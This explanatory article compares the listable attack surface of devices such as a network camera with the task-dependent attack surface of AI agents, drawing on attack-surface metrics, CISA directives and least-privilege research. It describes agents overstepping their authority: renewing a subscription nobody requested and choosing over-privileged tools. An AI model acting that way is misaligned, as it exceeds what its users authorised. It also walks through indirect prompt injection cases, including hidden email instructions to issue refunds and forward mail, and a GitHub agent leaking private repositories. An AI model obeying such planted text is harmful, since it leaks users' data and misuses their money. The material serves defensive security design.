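# Attack surfaces of AI agents compared with devices: why a map made in advance falls short

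## What an agent is made of, and the two systems compared here

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools to carry out a task. A chatbot answers a request with text, but an agent can also read a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or pay an invoice, because ordinary software around the model executes the actions it proposes. This ability also makes agents worth attacking, since anyone who can influence what the model proposes may be able to use the mailbox or the payment system too.

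A security team protecting a device such as a printer or a camera usually starts from its attack surface, the parts of the system through which an attacker can send data in, take data out or cause an action. The team lists and checks those parts, then goes over the list again at the next review. Whether it can list an agent's attack surface in advance in the same way depends on how agents work, particularly on where the text that steers them comes from.

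### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent takes text in and puts text out. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The software around it, called the harness, does those things, and the back-and-forth between harness and model is the agent loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the loop for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the same cycle lies at the core of other agents:

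1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model gets to read at one step: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to use with it.
3. If the model has proposed a call, the harness executes it.
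4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further call. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model doesn't have the file's contents, so it first proposes a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the output, and the model uses the file's text to work out its next step. One request can lead to hundreds of calls.

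The user typed very little of what the model reads. Before the user's request, Codex inserts a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, standing instructions from several places, and the name of the current folder. The context then keeps growing because each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a paragraph that arrived with the second tool call is normally still there at the fiftieth. When the text gets too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a condensed version.

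Each message in the starting context has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. This ranking works only to the extent that the model follows it, because no separate mechanism in the loop stops the model from acting on a sentence it found in a file.

The harness also does not necessarily confine the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, states that isolation depends on the environment where the agent runs and on the controls around it. For example, the Codex sandbox, a restricted space for running commands, covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools from other suppliers need their own safeguards.

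### Tools, credentials, memory and sub-agents

A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the values it accepts. The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions. Cyber agencies of five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that misleading descriptions make this choice unreliable, and that agents pick persuasively described tools more often.

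Many tools reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as calendars, databases and search engines. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that Anthropic created MCP because every new data source had needed its own custom-built connection. With MCP, whoever offers the data or service runs a server. The application that contains the agent connects to the server, requests a list of its tools and passes on the model's calls. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server; the application holds the full conversation and combines material from all the servers.

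The list of tools can change. Under the Model Context Protocol's draft rules, a server may offer different tools over time, and different tools to callers with different access rights. Bolin notes that a server can announce a change in the middle of a conversation. The standard is very widely used. When it released a new version in July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

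An agent also needs credentials to use most services. These are keys or tokens that serve as passwords for software. OpenAI points out that a valid token gives the agent access to a service but does not determine which of the available actions are part of its job. OpenAI therefore recommends short-lived credentials that cover one task and one service, and advises companies to keep them out of the text the model reads.

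Memory is text that the harness stores during one run and loads into the context of later runs. An agent can use it to keep a user's preferences from week to week, but a harmful instruction stored on Monday can also influence a task on Friday.

Some agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are agents with their own loops. A person typically designs the overall system, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some systems create sub-agents without anyone asking for them. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can affect the first.

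### Injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

In an indirect prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in content the agent reads redirect what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The harness loads these instructions into the context along with the code, and the model may treat them as part of the task. The attacker doesn't need to communicate with the agent directly, only to place text where the agent will read it.

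Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real products. Bing Chat, in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, could read the page on the user's screen, and they found that text on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see that text. They argued that such applications blur the line between data and instructions, since both reach the model as text, and compared processing untrusted documents to running a stranger's program. Bing Chat's behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds today, but the point about data and instructions has held up better. In August 2026 OpenAI was still advising companies to assume that context is untrusted and to prevent such text from authorising any consequential action on its own.

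The confused deputy is a much older problem. It occurs when someone tricks a program into using its legitimate access on behalf of a person who lacks that access. The name comes from an incident that Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

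Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and could not indicate which it was relying on when it wrote a given file. An agent with its own credentials that acts on text from many people is in much the same position. Hardy also observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

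Least privilege is the principle that a component should have only the access its current job requires. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access across the file system. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic in and out of the network. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Installing a patch does not require permission to delete those logs, and without that permission the agent could not have deleted them.

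Applying least privilege means dividing access into permissions that can be withheld separately. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing it. An agent may need narrower permissions than that, because permission to send email covers both the message its user wants and the one an attacker wants. Least privilege limits what a deceived agent can do, but the agent can still misuse whatever access its job requires.

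### The camera and the office assistant

OpenAI uses invoice handling to show how an agent differs from conventional software. Conventional software checks each invoice against fixed rules and stops when it meets something outside them. An agent might find that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, infer that renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and try to pay for it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, although nobody asked it to enter into a new contract. Without any attacker involved, the agent has combined permitted steps into a course of action that its developers may not have anticipated.

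An agent's owner can still list its tools and credentials, much as a camera's owner can list what the camera connects to. People disagree about how much such a list reveals about the ways in, the ways out and the actions an attacker could cause. That is easier to judge with specific examples, so the next paragraphs describe an invented camera and an invented agent.

The device is a network camera that connects to two other machines. It gets new versions of its software from its maker's update server and stores its video on a local recorder.

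The agent is an office assistant that works for one user at a company with customers. It has eight tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| read_email | Reads messages in the user's mailbox |
| search_web | Searches the web and returns what it finds |
| read_customer_record | Reads the company's record on a customer, which includes notes written by customers |
| check_calendar | Reads the user's calendar |
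| create_draft | Saves an email without sending it |
| update_calendar | Adds or changes entries in the user's own calendar; it cannot send invitations |
| send_email | Sends an email |
| issue_refund | Refunds a customer's order |

Unless someone restricts it, the assistant has all eight tools available whatever the user asks for. The user gives it three tasks:

- **Task A:** summarise today's email.
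- **Task B:** answer a customer's question by email.
- **Task C:** refund an order and confirm the refund by email.

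## What a device's attack surface is, and why it can be listed

Of the two systems, the camera is much easier to map. Methods for mapping such devices go back to the early 2000s, when researchers wanted a way to tell whether a new version of Windows was harder to attack than the one before.

### Counting opportunities for attack

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, introduced the idea of an attack surface informally in 2003. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, developed it into a measure because they were unhappy with the two usual ways of measuring security. Counting the bugs found in a program's code leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives easily exploited bugs the same weight as ones that are hard to exploit. Counting how often a system appears in public security bulletins ignores how its owner has set it up. They proposed counting attack opportunities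 instead, meaning the features of a running system that attackers are most likely to use.

For Windows, they settled on twenty such features, including open sockets (points where a program waits for connections), services (programs that run in the background), guest accounts, and files that anybody may change. Each instance of a feature adds a weight to the total. An open socket adds 1.0, and a named pipe, which outsiders usually cannot reach over the internet, adds 0.8. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and another 0.9 if it runs with an administrator's rights, so a service that does both adds 2.1.

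Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server switched on scored 598.3. After the researchers followed Microsoft's security checklist, turning off services and removing unneeded accounts, it scored 395.4. The score for Windows 2000 fell from 342.2 to 305.1. The lower scores matched experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines set up according to the checklists. But the twenty features used in the score came from past attacks on Windows, so we would expect some agreement with those attacks.

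The list had a use apart from the score. Windows 2000 came with the web server already running, and many people whose machines caught the Code Red or Nimda worm, including one of the paper's three authors, didn't know the server was there.

Howard and colleagues also warned against relying on the total, because adding sockets and accounts together mixes different units. They thought comparing a Windows score with a Linux score would be a big mistake, because the two systems have different features and face different threats. Each score described one configuration, measured just after the machine had started. An owner who later turned features on could make the system as exposed as the older one.

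### Entry points, exit points, channels and data

The Windows count needed an expert to choose the features and set the weights. *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) replaced the expert's list with definitions that apply to any program. It models a system and its surroundings as machines that change state by performing actions. Some actions take data in, some send data out, and some are internal. The surroundings consist of a user (the attacker), a store of shared data, and all other systems.

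The definitions refer to methods, the named pieces of code that make up a program:

- A **direct entry point** is a method that receives data straight from the surroundings. Somebody outside may call it and pass it data, it may read from the shared store, or it may call another system and get a result back.
- An **indirect entry point** is a method that receives such data from another method of the same system. When a web server takes a login and hands it to its authentication module, the method in that module is an indirect entry point.
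- A **direct exit point** is a method that sends data out, for example by writing to a log file.
- An **indirect exit point** is a method whose data leaves the system through another method.
- A **channel** is a means of connecting to the system, such as a socket.
- An **untrusted data item** is a file, cookie, database record or other lasting piece of data that the system reads or writes and the attacker can reach too. An attacker can change a file today and wait for the system to read it tomorrow.

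The attack surface is then three lists, written ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M contains the methods that serve as entry and exit points, C the channels and I the untrusted data items. A potential attack in this model is any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system. If system A has everything on system B's lists and at least one more item, then, other things being equal, A allows every potential attack that B allows and at least one more. In the proof, an extra method on A can appear in a sequence of actions that is impossible on B, because B lacks that method. The theorem compares opportunities for attack and does not measure how many attacks would succeed.

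Since some items matter more than others, Manadhata and colleagues weighted each one by the ratio of damage potential to effort. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the item. For a method it depends on the privileges the method runs with, for a channel on its protocol, and for a data item on its type, because a file can contain a program and an entry in the Windows registry cannot. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use the item at all. Writing *der* for the ratio, they defined the size of the surface as three sums:

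$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} der(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} der(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} der(d) \right\rangle$$

A full estimate of risk would multiply each ratio by the probability that the item has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Those probabilities are very hard to estimate, so the measure sets them all to 1. This assumes that every method has a flaw, even if nobody has discovered it yet, so the result reflects how exposed a system is and not the quality of its code.

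### Two mail servers compared

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) applied the measure to two IMAP servers, which give people access to email stored on a central machine. The two servers, Courier-IMAP and Cyrus, did the same job with about the same amount of code, nearly 33,000 and 34,000 lines.

To find direct entry and exit points, they searched the code for calls to standard functions that read or write data. To find channels and data items, they ran each server in its default configuration and watched what it opened. They gave a method a damage value of 5 if it ran as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine, and 3 if it ran as an ordinary logged-in user. The effort value was 1 if an attacker could reach the method without logging in and 3 if a login was necessary. Each method's weight was its damage value divided by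 its effort value, so a root method counted 5 if it was open to anyone and 5/3 if it required a login.

| Part of the surface | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items | 72.13 | 66.50 |

The channel figures are simple sums. Courier opened two channels that anyone on the network could reach, which counted 1 each, and one local channel that required a login, which counted 1/4. Cyrus had one more network channel, through which users could edit their mail filters. The paper gives Courier's methods total as 522.00, but its counts and weights add up to 473.67, so there is an error somewhere. Courier's methods total is larger than Cyrus's with either figure.

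The three sums stay separate, so neither server is better overall. An administrator worried mainly about an intruder gaining higher privileges on the machine would choose Cyrus, and one worried about open channels would choose Courier.

Manadhata and colleagues varied the weights to see how much they affected the results. Courier's methods total stayed larger for almost every choice, because Courier had far more entry and exit points. The result was less stable for two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which had 107 and 109 such points. With a small gap between privilege levels and a large one between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With a large gap between privilege levels and a moderate one between access levels, the order reversed, with ProFTPD at 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD at 1,672.1. The list of entry and exit points was the same in both calculations. People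 can therefore disagree about which server is riskier and still agree on what there is to attack, which is what matters for deciding whether a surface can be mapped.

The evidence that the score tracks real risk is moderate. In a survey of twenty experienced system administrators, most agreed that methods, channels and data were the right things to count, but the answers on protocols and data types were not statistically significant. Manadhata and Wing (*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, 2011) later reported that most security patches in open-source programs such as Firefox reduced the score, as one would expect if it tracked risk. They also scored three versions of a core component of SAP's business software, and the results agreed with what people already believed about the versions' relative security, which is a weaker test than comparing the scores with actual break-ins.

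### What the measurement assumes

Manadhata and his co-authors defined a system's attack surface relative to its surroundings, so a fair comparison must place both systems in the same surroundings and assume the same attacker. They also compared only systems of a similar kind, because the sums can mislead otherwise. A system with 1,000 entry points that each add 1 to the total scores higher than a system with a single entry point that adds 999, although most people would consider the first safer.

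Somebody must also be able to inspect the system. The method needs the program's source code, and Manadhata and Wing acknowledged in *An Attack Surface Metric* that this is not always available for commercial software. Even with the code, Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace indirect entry and exit points automatically. They identified only some of the indirect entry points in the mail servers and none in the file-transfer servers, so their figures are too low. They listed the channels by watching the programs run, which worked because each server opened all its channels at startup. They cautioned that complex software may not do this, and an observer who stops watching too early will miss any channels opened later.

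The measure covers only attacks in which data enters or leaves through the system's methods and channels, so it excludes side-channel attacks, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use.

For the comparison with agents, the formal model's most important assumption is that the program defines every action before any data arrives, including the precondition that determines when the action can happen and the postcondition that determines what it changes. Incoming data can influence which actions happen and in what order, but it cannot add an action unless the code has a flaw that lets it. Howard and colleagues described such flaws as differences between a system's intended and actual behaviour. In their standard example, a program should report an error when it receives text that is too long, but instead it runs part of the text as code. In ordinary software, somebody can repair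 this fault.

### How security teams map devices

A company that buys a printer or a camera rarely has the source code, so its security team maps the device from outside. The team first finds the machines on the network, then checks which ports are open on each one and which program is answering at each port. A port is a numbered point at which a program can accept connections. If a scanner can identify the program and its version, it can look them up in a list of known vulnerabilities.

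*BOD 23-01*, a directive that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2022, made this routine mandatory for civilian federal agencies. It separated asset discovery, which identifies machines and their network addresses, from vulnerability enumeration, which checks them for outdated software, missing updates and wrong settings. From April 2023, agencies had to run automated discovery every 7 days and start a vulnerability scan of everything they had discovered every 14 days. Their scanners' descriptions of known weaknesses could be at most 24 hours behind the supplier's latest release. Agencies also had to be able to start an extra search within 72 hours of a request from CISA.

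Discovery can work without special access to the machines. A team can send test messages, watch network traffic or search existing logs. A proper vulnerability scan needs more access, because much of what makes a machine vulnerable can't be seen from outside. CISA therefore told agencies to log in to servers, laptops and network equipment for the scan wherever the technology allowed it, or to install a program on them that reports from within.

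The result of such a scan is a static map, a description of an attack surface that people make in advance and treat as valid until the next review. The intervals determine how out of date the map may get. A weekly search is reasonable for printers, because a printer with one open port on Monday will probably have the same port open on Thursday. But the danger can change even when the printer doesn't. If a researcher publishes a flaw in its software on Tuesday, the ways in are the same, but one of them has become more dangerous. The descriptions of weaknesses therefore had to be updated daily, although the search for machines was only weekly.

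When CISA announced a later directive, BOD 26-04, which reworked two older ones on repairing vulnerabilities, it warned that AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on machines that lack it. The new directive ranks repairs partly by how exposed each machine is, so an agency needs an up-to-date list of its machines to follow it.

### The camera's profile

A scan shows what a device exposes at the moment, which may be more than it needs. The device's maker is better placed to know what it needs, and can publish that information using an internet standard called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD, RFC 8520). When the device joins a network, it supplies the web address of a file that lists the connections it requires. Software on the network downloads the file and converts the list into rules for the router or switch, which can then block all other connections.

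The maker cannot know the recorder's address in each customer's building, so the file can refer to a role, such as the machine that controls this device. The customer's administrator then specifies which machine has that role.

For the invented camera, the profile in plain language would be as follows.

| Other machine | What the connection is for | Who may open it |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's update server | Downloading new software, over an encrypted web connection | The camera |
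| The local recorder | Storing video, on one fixed port | The camera |
| Any other machine | No connection allowed | Nobody |

A real camera's list would usually be a few lines longer but would still fit on one page. The camera may have to look up the update server's address and set its clock, and many cameras have a settings page that people open in a browser.

The profile maps easily onto the formal model. The camera's two connections are its channels. The code that downloads the update and the code that handles the recorder's replies are direct entry points. The installer is an indirect entry point because it gets the update from the downloading code. The code that sends the video is an exit point. The update file and any stored video that the camera reads back are untrusted data items.

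The list lets the owner ask specific questions. Does the camera check the maker's digital signature before it installs an update? Can anyone else on the local network impersonate the recorder? The profile does not contain the answers. If an attacker takes over the update server, the attack will arrive over a permitted connection, and no network rule will protect against somebody who opens the camera's case. But if the network enforces the profile, an attacker who gets into the camera cannot use it to reach the payroll system, because that connection is not on the list.

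If the maker has published no profile, the owner can record the camera's traffic for a while and write one from the recording. Like watching the mail servers run, this can miss rare behavior. A two-week recording could easily miss a camera's monthly contact with the update server, and a profile based on that recording would block the next update.

The lens brings in more data than either network connection, and strangers control some of that data. Someone could hold up a sign telling the camera to send its video to another address. The camera would only record the sign, because the code that chooses where to send video takes no input from the picture. An owner can therefore write the profile without knowing what the camera will record.

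### Laptops, phones and containers

The camera is an easy example because it does so little. Other computers have attack surfaces that are harder to list, and a fair comparison with agents has to include them.

A laptop with a web browser has no short profile, because its maker cannot predict which sites the owner will visit. A profile that allowed only the necessary connections would have to allow most of the web. The browser also runs small programs that come with web pages. Howard and colleagues accounted for this by grouping browsers and mail programs with software that interprets what it receives. Three of their twenty features concerned whether such programs would run scripts or similar active content.

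They also worked through a real case from 2002. The Windows component that displayed web pages could not safely handle an embedded object longer than 512 bytes, and an attacker could exploit this to run any code with the user's rights. The victim only had to visit the attacker's website or preview an email from the attacker, because the mail program used the same component to display messages. Someone listing the laptop's programs in advance could have identified the component and both routes to it, but not the specific page or email that would carry the attack.

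Even a list of components can be too long to complete. Before Manadhata and Wing had the formal model, they measured Linux by counting fourteen types of feature that had appeared in past attacks, because they considered it impractical to list all of its actions and resources. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces (2015)* estimated the attack surface of Windows 8 from stack traces, records of the code that was running when a program crashed. The approximation covered 48.4% of the system's program files, and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. That is a useful guide to where to look first, but about one known vulnerability in twenty was in the files it left out.

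Security teams still scan laptops, and CISA explicitly included those that leave the office. A scan lists programs, versions and settings but doesn't predict what the user will open. That list is enough for many purposes, because the text of a web page does not ordinarily determine which of the laptop's files the browser will send somewhere. An attacker who wants to control that needs a flaw in the browser or help from the user. Users do help when a message deceives them, and neither the formal model nor a port scan includes the user.

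A phone has the same problem with browsing, and its list of programs changes whenever the owner installs an app. Each new app adds its own entry points and usually connects to its maker's servers. An employer that manages the phone can maintain an automatically updated list of apps, versions and permissions, but the list may be wrong between updates. CISA required agencies to scan phones only where they had the capability.

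Short-lived cloud workloads are also hard to list, because they can appear and disappear between scans. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and a cloud system can start one to handle a burst of work and delete it minutes later. A weekly network scan has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of catching a container that exists for an hour. CISA left containers out of its directive as ephemeral, meaning too short-lived to report.

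A container may be simpler than a laptop because it often does one job and starts from an image, a stored template with the program and its files. A team can examine the image before any container starts, list the program's ports and connections, and apply the result to every copy. The list of running containers may be out of date within minutes, but the description of what each one can do stays correct until the image or its settings change.

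### The properties that make a surface listable

The camera's attack surface is easy to list because the camera has a narrow purpose, so it needs few connections and an unexpected one stands out. The camera also changes slowly, mostly when the maker releases an update, so last week's list is probably still right. Its code determines what it does with the data it receives, so the owner can know which connections it can open without predicting every picture or file.

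The harder cases lack some of these properties. The laptop has a broad purpose and runs some code from outside, such as scripts in web pages, although the browser restricts what they can do. The phone changes with every app. Containers come and go too quickly for a weekly scan, but each has a fixed image that a team can examine instead. In each case the team can still list something stable, such as the installed programs or the image, and check it again when it changes.

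In this comparison, "device" means a system that has a narrow purpose, changes slowly and behaves in ways fixed by its code. A data-centre server that runs only a mail program fits that description better than a laptop does, although few people would call the server a device. The office assistant could run on an identical server, and a port scan of that server would give the same result whether the assistant was summarising email or issuing a refund.

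## How an agent's attack surface changes with the task

The office assistant reads different text for each task. For task A it reads today's email, which anyone with the user's address may have written. For task B it may also read web pages and the notes that a customer typed into the company's records. The older definition of an attack surface, with its lists of methods, channels and untrusted data items, can describe all of this, but each task needs its own lists.

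### The older definition applied to the assistant

An email fits the older definition of an untrusted data item well. A stranger writes it, the mail server stores it, and read_email later brings it into the agent's context. Web pages and customers' notes also fit, as do calendar entries if outsiders can send the user invitations. The code behind each reading tool is a direct entry point, while the code behind send_email and issue_refund is a direct exit point because it passes data to another system.

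Tool descriptions also belong on the list if someone outside the company writes them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested the same hostile text in a tool's result and in its description, with the task and the harness unchanged. Some models were more vulnerable to the text in the result and others to the text in the description, so a company that tests only tool results could pick the less safe of two models.

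Newer definitions written for agents are narrower. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that help with everyday tasks, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary with an assumed level of access can influence the agent's behaviour during a run. This definition covers the ways an adversary can reach the agent but has no separate category for data leaving it, so the older definition is more useful for an assistant that handles private email.

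The weights carry over less well than the lists. In *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing scored only the SAP component's methods, because the component kept no stored data and opened a single channel. They based the scores on SAP's own ratings of how severe different attacks would be. Data passed in directly by a caller counted 35, data from a store 18, and data returned by another system 1. For the assistant, these weights would rank search results lowest, although a web page is one of the easiest places for a stranger to leave text. The low weight made sense for SAP because the component's code determined what happened to a reply from another system, whereas an agent's model reads the reply as text and may act on it.

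The larger difference is that the items on the assistant's list depend on the request, whereas the camera reads update files and stored video whatever it is filming.

| Task | Content the assistant reads | Who may have written it | Tools it needs that change or send something |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: summarise today's email | Today's messages | Anyone with the user's address | None |
| B: answer a customer's question | The question, the customer's record, perhaps some web pages | The customer, and the owners of those pages | create_draft, send_email |
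| C: refund an order and confirm it | The customer's request and record | The customer | issue_refund, send_email |

The table assumes that the user wants the answer in task B saved as a draft before it is sent, and the confirmation in task C sent directly. An attacker who controls a web page can't get anything into task A if the assistant doesn't search the web. A stranger who emails the user this morning gets text into task A, but not into task C if the assistant opens only the customer's message.

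### What the agent can reach, what it needs and what it used

An agent's "attack surface" can mean three different things. The reachable surface is all the data, actions and destinations that the agent's tools and permissions allow. The task footprint is the content the agent reads and the tools, data and destinations it needs for one task. The observed footprint is the reads, calls and destinations recorded during a run.

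*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) illustrates the gap with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. If the user signs the assistant in with an older type of access token that covers everything the user can open, it gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools, and only in that repository. If the log shows that it opened a second repository, its observed footprint was larger than its task footprint.

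The user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then to work in another repository. Each request changes the access the agent needs, but the access it has stays the same until somebody changes its token or tools.

As long as the permissions work, the observed footprint cannot extend beyond the reachable surface, but it can be larger or smaller than the task footprint. Parkinson and his co-authors cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool in over 30% of cases. A run may also use less than the same task will need another time. The assistant might answer one customer from the company's records alone but need to search the web for the next.

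Large gaps between permitted and actual use are common in ordinary computing too. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which Parkinson and colleagues also cite, accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In conventional software, an unused permission mostly sits idle until someone finds a flaw in the program or steals its credentials, whereas an agent may start using one because of a sentence in an email.

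The task footprint is the hardest of these to determine, because someone has to decide what a request includes. *SkillScope* (2026) studied this problem for skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It classifies an action as over-privileged if it is unnecessary for the task or exceeds the authority conveyed by the user's request. Reading a customer's record is therefore legitimate in task B and over-privileged in task A. Necessity alone would be too weak a test, because renewing the document-signing subscription in OpenAI's invoice example might have been necessary to keep processing the invoices.

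Models cannot yet reliably infer which permissions a task needs before it begins. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, a test of this ability in which ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often allowed too much. Errors increased when requests were incomplete or loosely defined, as many office requests are.

A list of tool names is also too coarse to serve as a footprint. The same paper points out that the meaning of a call depends on its arguments, the current state of the environment and what the call ends up doing. Task B includes emailing the customer who asked the question but not sending the same text to an unknown address, though both are calls to send_email. Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of its guidance on securing AI systems, recommends adapting an agent's privileges to the user's query and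 to trusted information about the situation.

### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI uses three terms in its guide for corporate security teams. Reachable surface, as above, means the data, systems, actions and destinations an agent can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm the agent could still do with security controls in force. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

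OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can complete by sending, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive record and may be able to disclose its contents by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises companies to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send out. Although reading a record changes nothing in the company's systems, disclosing its contents may be impossible to undo.

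If the office assistant works without approvals, the most harmful action it can complete is a refund or an email to an outsider, whichever would hurt the company more. If a manager has to approve both, the most it can do directly is change the user's calendar or save a draft, but it could still leak part of a customer's record in a web search query.

Two companies can give an agent the same tools but differ greatly in how much harm an attacker could do through it, because they set different limits on those tools. A limit of £50 per refund leaves issue_refund in place but greatly reduces the harm from a single call. It gives less protection if an attacker persuades the agent to issue two hundred refunds, so the company would also need to limit the daily total.

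These terms help a team decide what to ask about an agent, but OpenAI gives no formula for any of them. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same assistant's reachable surface is moderate or broad without either being wrong.

### Counting risky tools at each step

A preprint from June 2026 offers something more exact. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat the set of tools the model can see at a given step as a surface that the defender controls. They rate each tool by what it can do:

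- A **low** rating is for tools that only read, or whose effects stay within the agent's own working state.
- A **medium** rating is for tools that change the user's own data in a way that is reversible or does limited damage.
- A **high** rating is for tools whose effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or involve moving something of value.

Writing $V_t$ for the tools visible at step $t$, they define three measures:

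$$AS(V_t) = \text{the number of tools in } V_t \text{ with a medium or high rating}$$

$$WAS(V_t) = \sum_{i \in V_t} risk(i), \qquad risk(\text{low}) = 0,\ risk(\text{medium}) = 1,\ risk(\text{high}) = 4$$

$$UE(V_t) = \text{the number of medium or high tools in } V_t \text{ without the required authorisation}$$

AS is a plain count, WAS gives more weight to severe tools, and UE counts the tools that are visible too early or should not be visible at all. Iyer and Babu use the measures to evaluate a method that hides risky tools until a task needs them and someone has authorised them.

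Their ratings transfer easily to the office assistant. They rate create_draft medium and send_email high. They also rate a tool that updates calendar events medium and one that transfers money high, and these are close to update_calendar and issue_refund. The assistant's other four tools only read, so they get a low rating.

| Tools visible to the model | Risky tools (AS) | Weighted sum (WAS) |
|---|---|---|
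| All eight | 4 | 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10 |
| Only those task A needs | 0 | 0 |
| Only those task B needs | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Only those task C needs | 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Tasks B and C have the same count, but C has a higher weighted sum because it involves moving money as well as sending a message. A real deployment can have far more tools. When all 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test registry are visible, the count is 26 and the weighted sum is 95, which works out to 23 high-risk tools and 3 medium-risk ones.

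The numbers depend on judgement. Two people rated the tools in the registry independently and disagreed on some, including whether saving a draft is low or medium risk and whether a calendar update should be high if it could move a legal deadline. Iyer and Babu settled these disagreements by taking the higher rating. If the office assistant's user were a lawyer and update_calendar were rated high, the weighted sum for all eight tools would be 13 instead of 10. If create_draft were rated low, task B would have a count of 1 and a weighted sum of 4.

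The weight of 4 is also a choice. Iyer and Babu describe it as the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium ones, although 3 would do that too. They report that their method gives the same results with 3 or 5 once they adjust another setting to match, and they consider the order of the weights more important than their exact values. Comparing two agents by their weighted sums requires more care, because a different weight could reverse their ranking. For example, five medium-risk tools score higher than one high-risk tool with a weight of 4, but lower with a weight of 6.

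The measure of unauthorised tools (UE) can change during a task even if the visible tools stay the same. Suppose each of the four risky tools needs its own approval, and in task C the user first approves the refund and then confirms who should receive the email. With all eight tools visible, UE starts at 4, falls to 3 after the refund approval and ends at 2, because nobody has authorised a draft or a calendar change. With only task C's tools visible, UE goes from 2 to 1 to 0. The approvals have to come from a trusted step, such as the user pressing a button. If the software accepted a sentence in an email as approval, UE could fall to zero without anyone approving anything.

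### What a hijacked agent can call

Suppose a stranger sends the user an email this morning with hidden instructions to refund an order and forward the ten latest messages to an outside address. The user then asks for task A. The assistant has to read the email to summarise it, so the instructions enter its context. The task needs no risky tools, but if all eight tools are available and the model follows the instructions, it can call issue_refund and send_email.

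The task determines which outsiders can get text into the agent, and the permissions determine what the agent can do if one of them succeeds. The table shows zeros for task A because the task needs none of the four risky tools. Unless the harness withholds those tools, an attacker can still use all four, and the weighted sum is 10, as in tasks B and C.

Iyer and Babu use nearly the same example. They argue that if an agent has tools for sending, forwarding and deleting email available while it summarises an attacker's message, the defence depends entirely on the model refusing the attacker's instructions. The GitHub assistant is a real case. According to a report that Parkinson and his co-authors cite, a malicious instruction in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. They note that a token with read access to just one repository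 would have prevented the leak.

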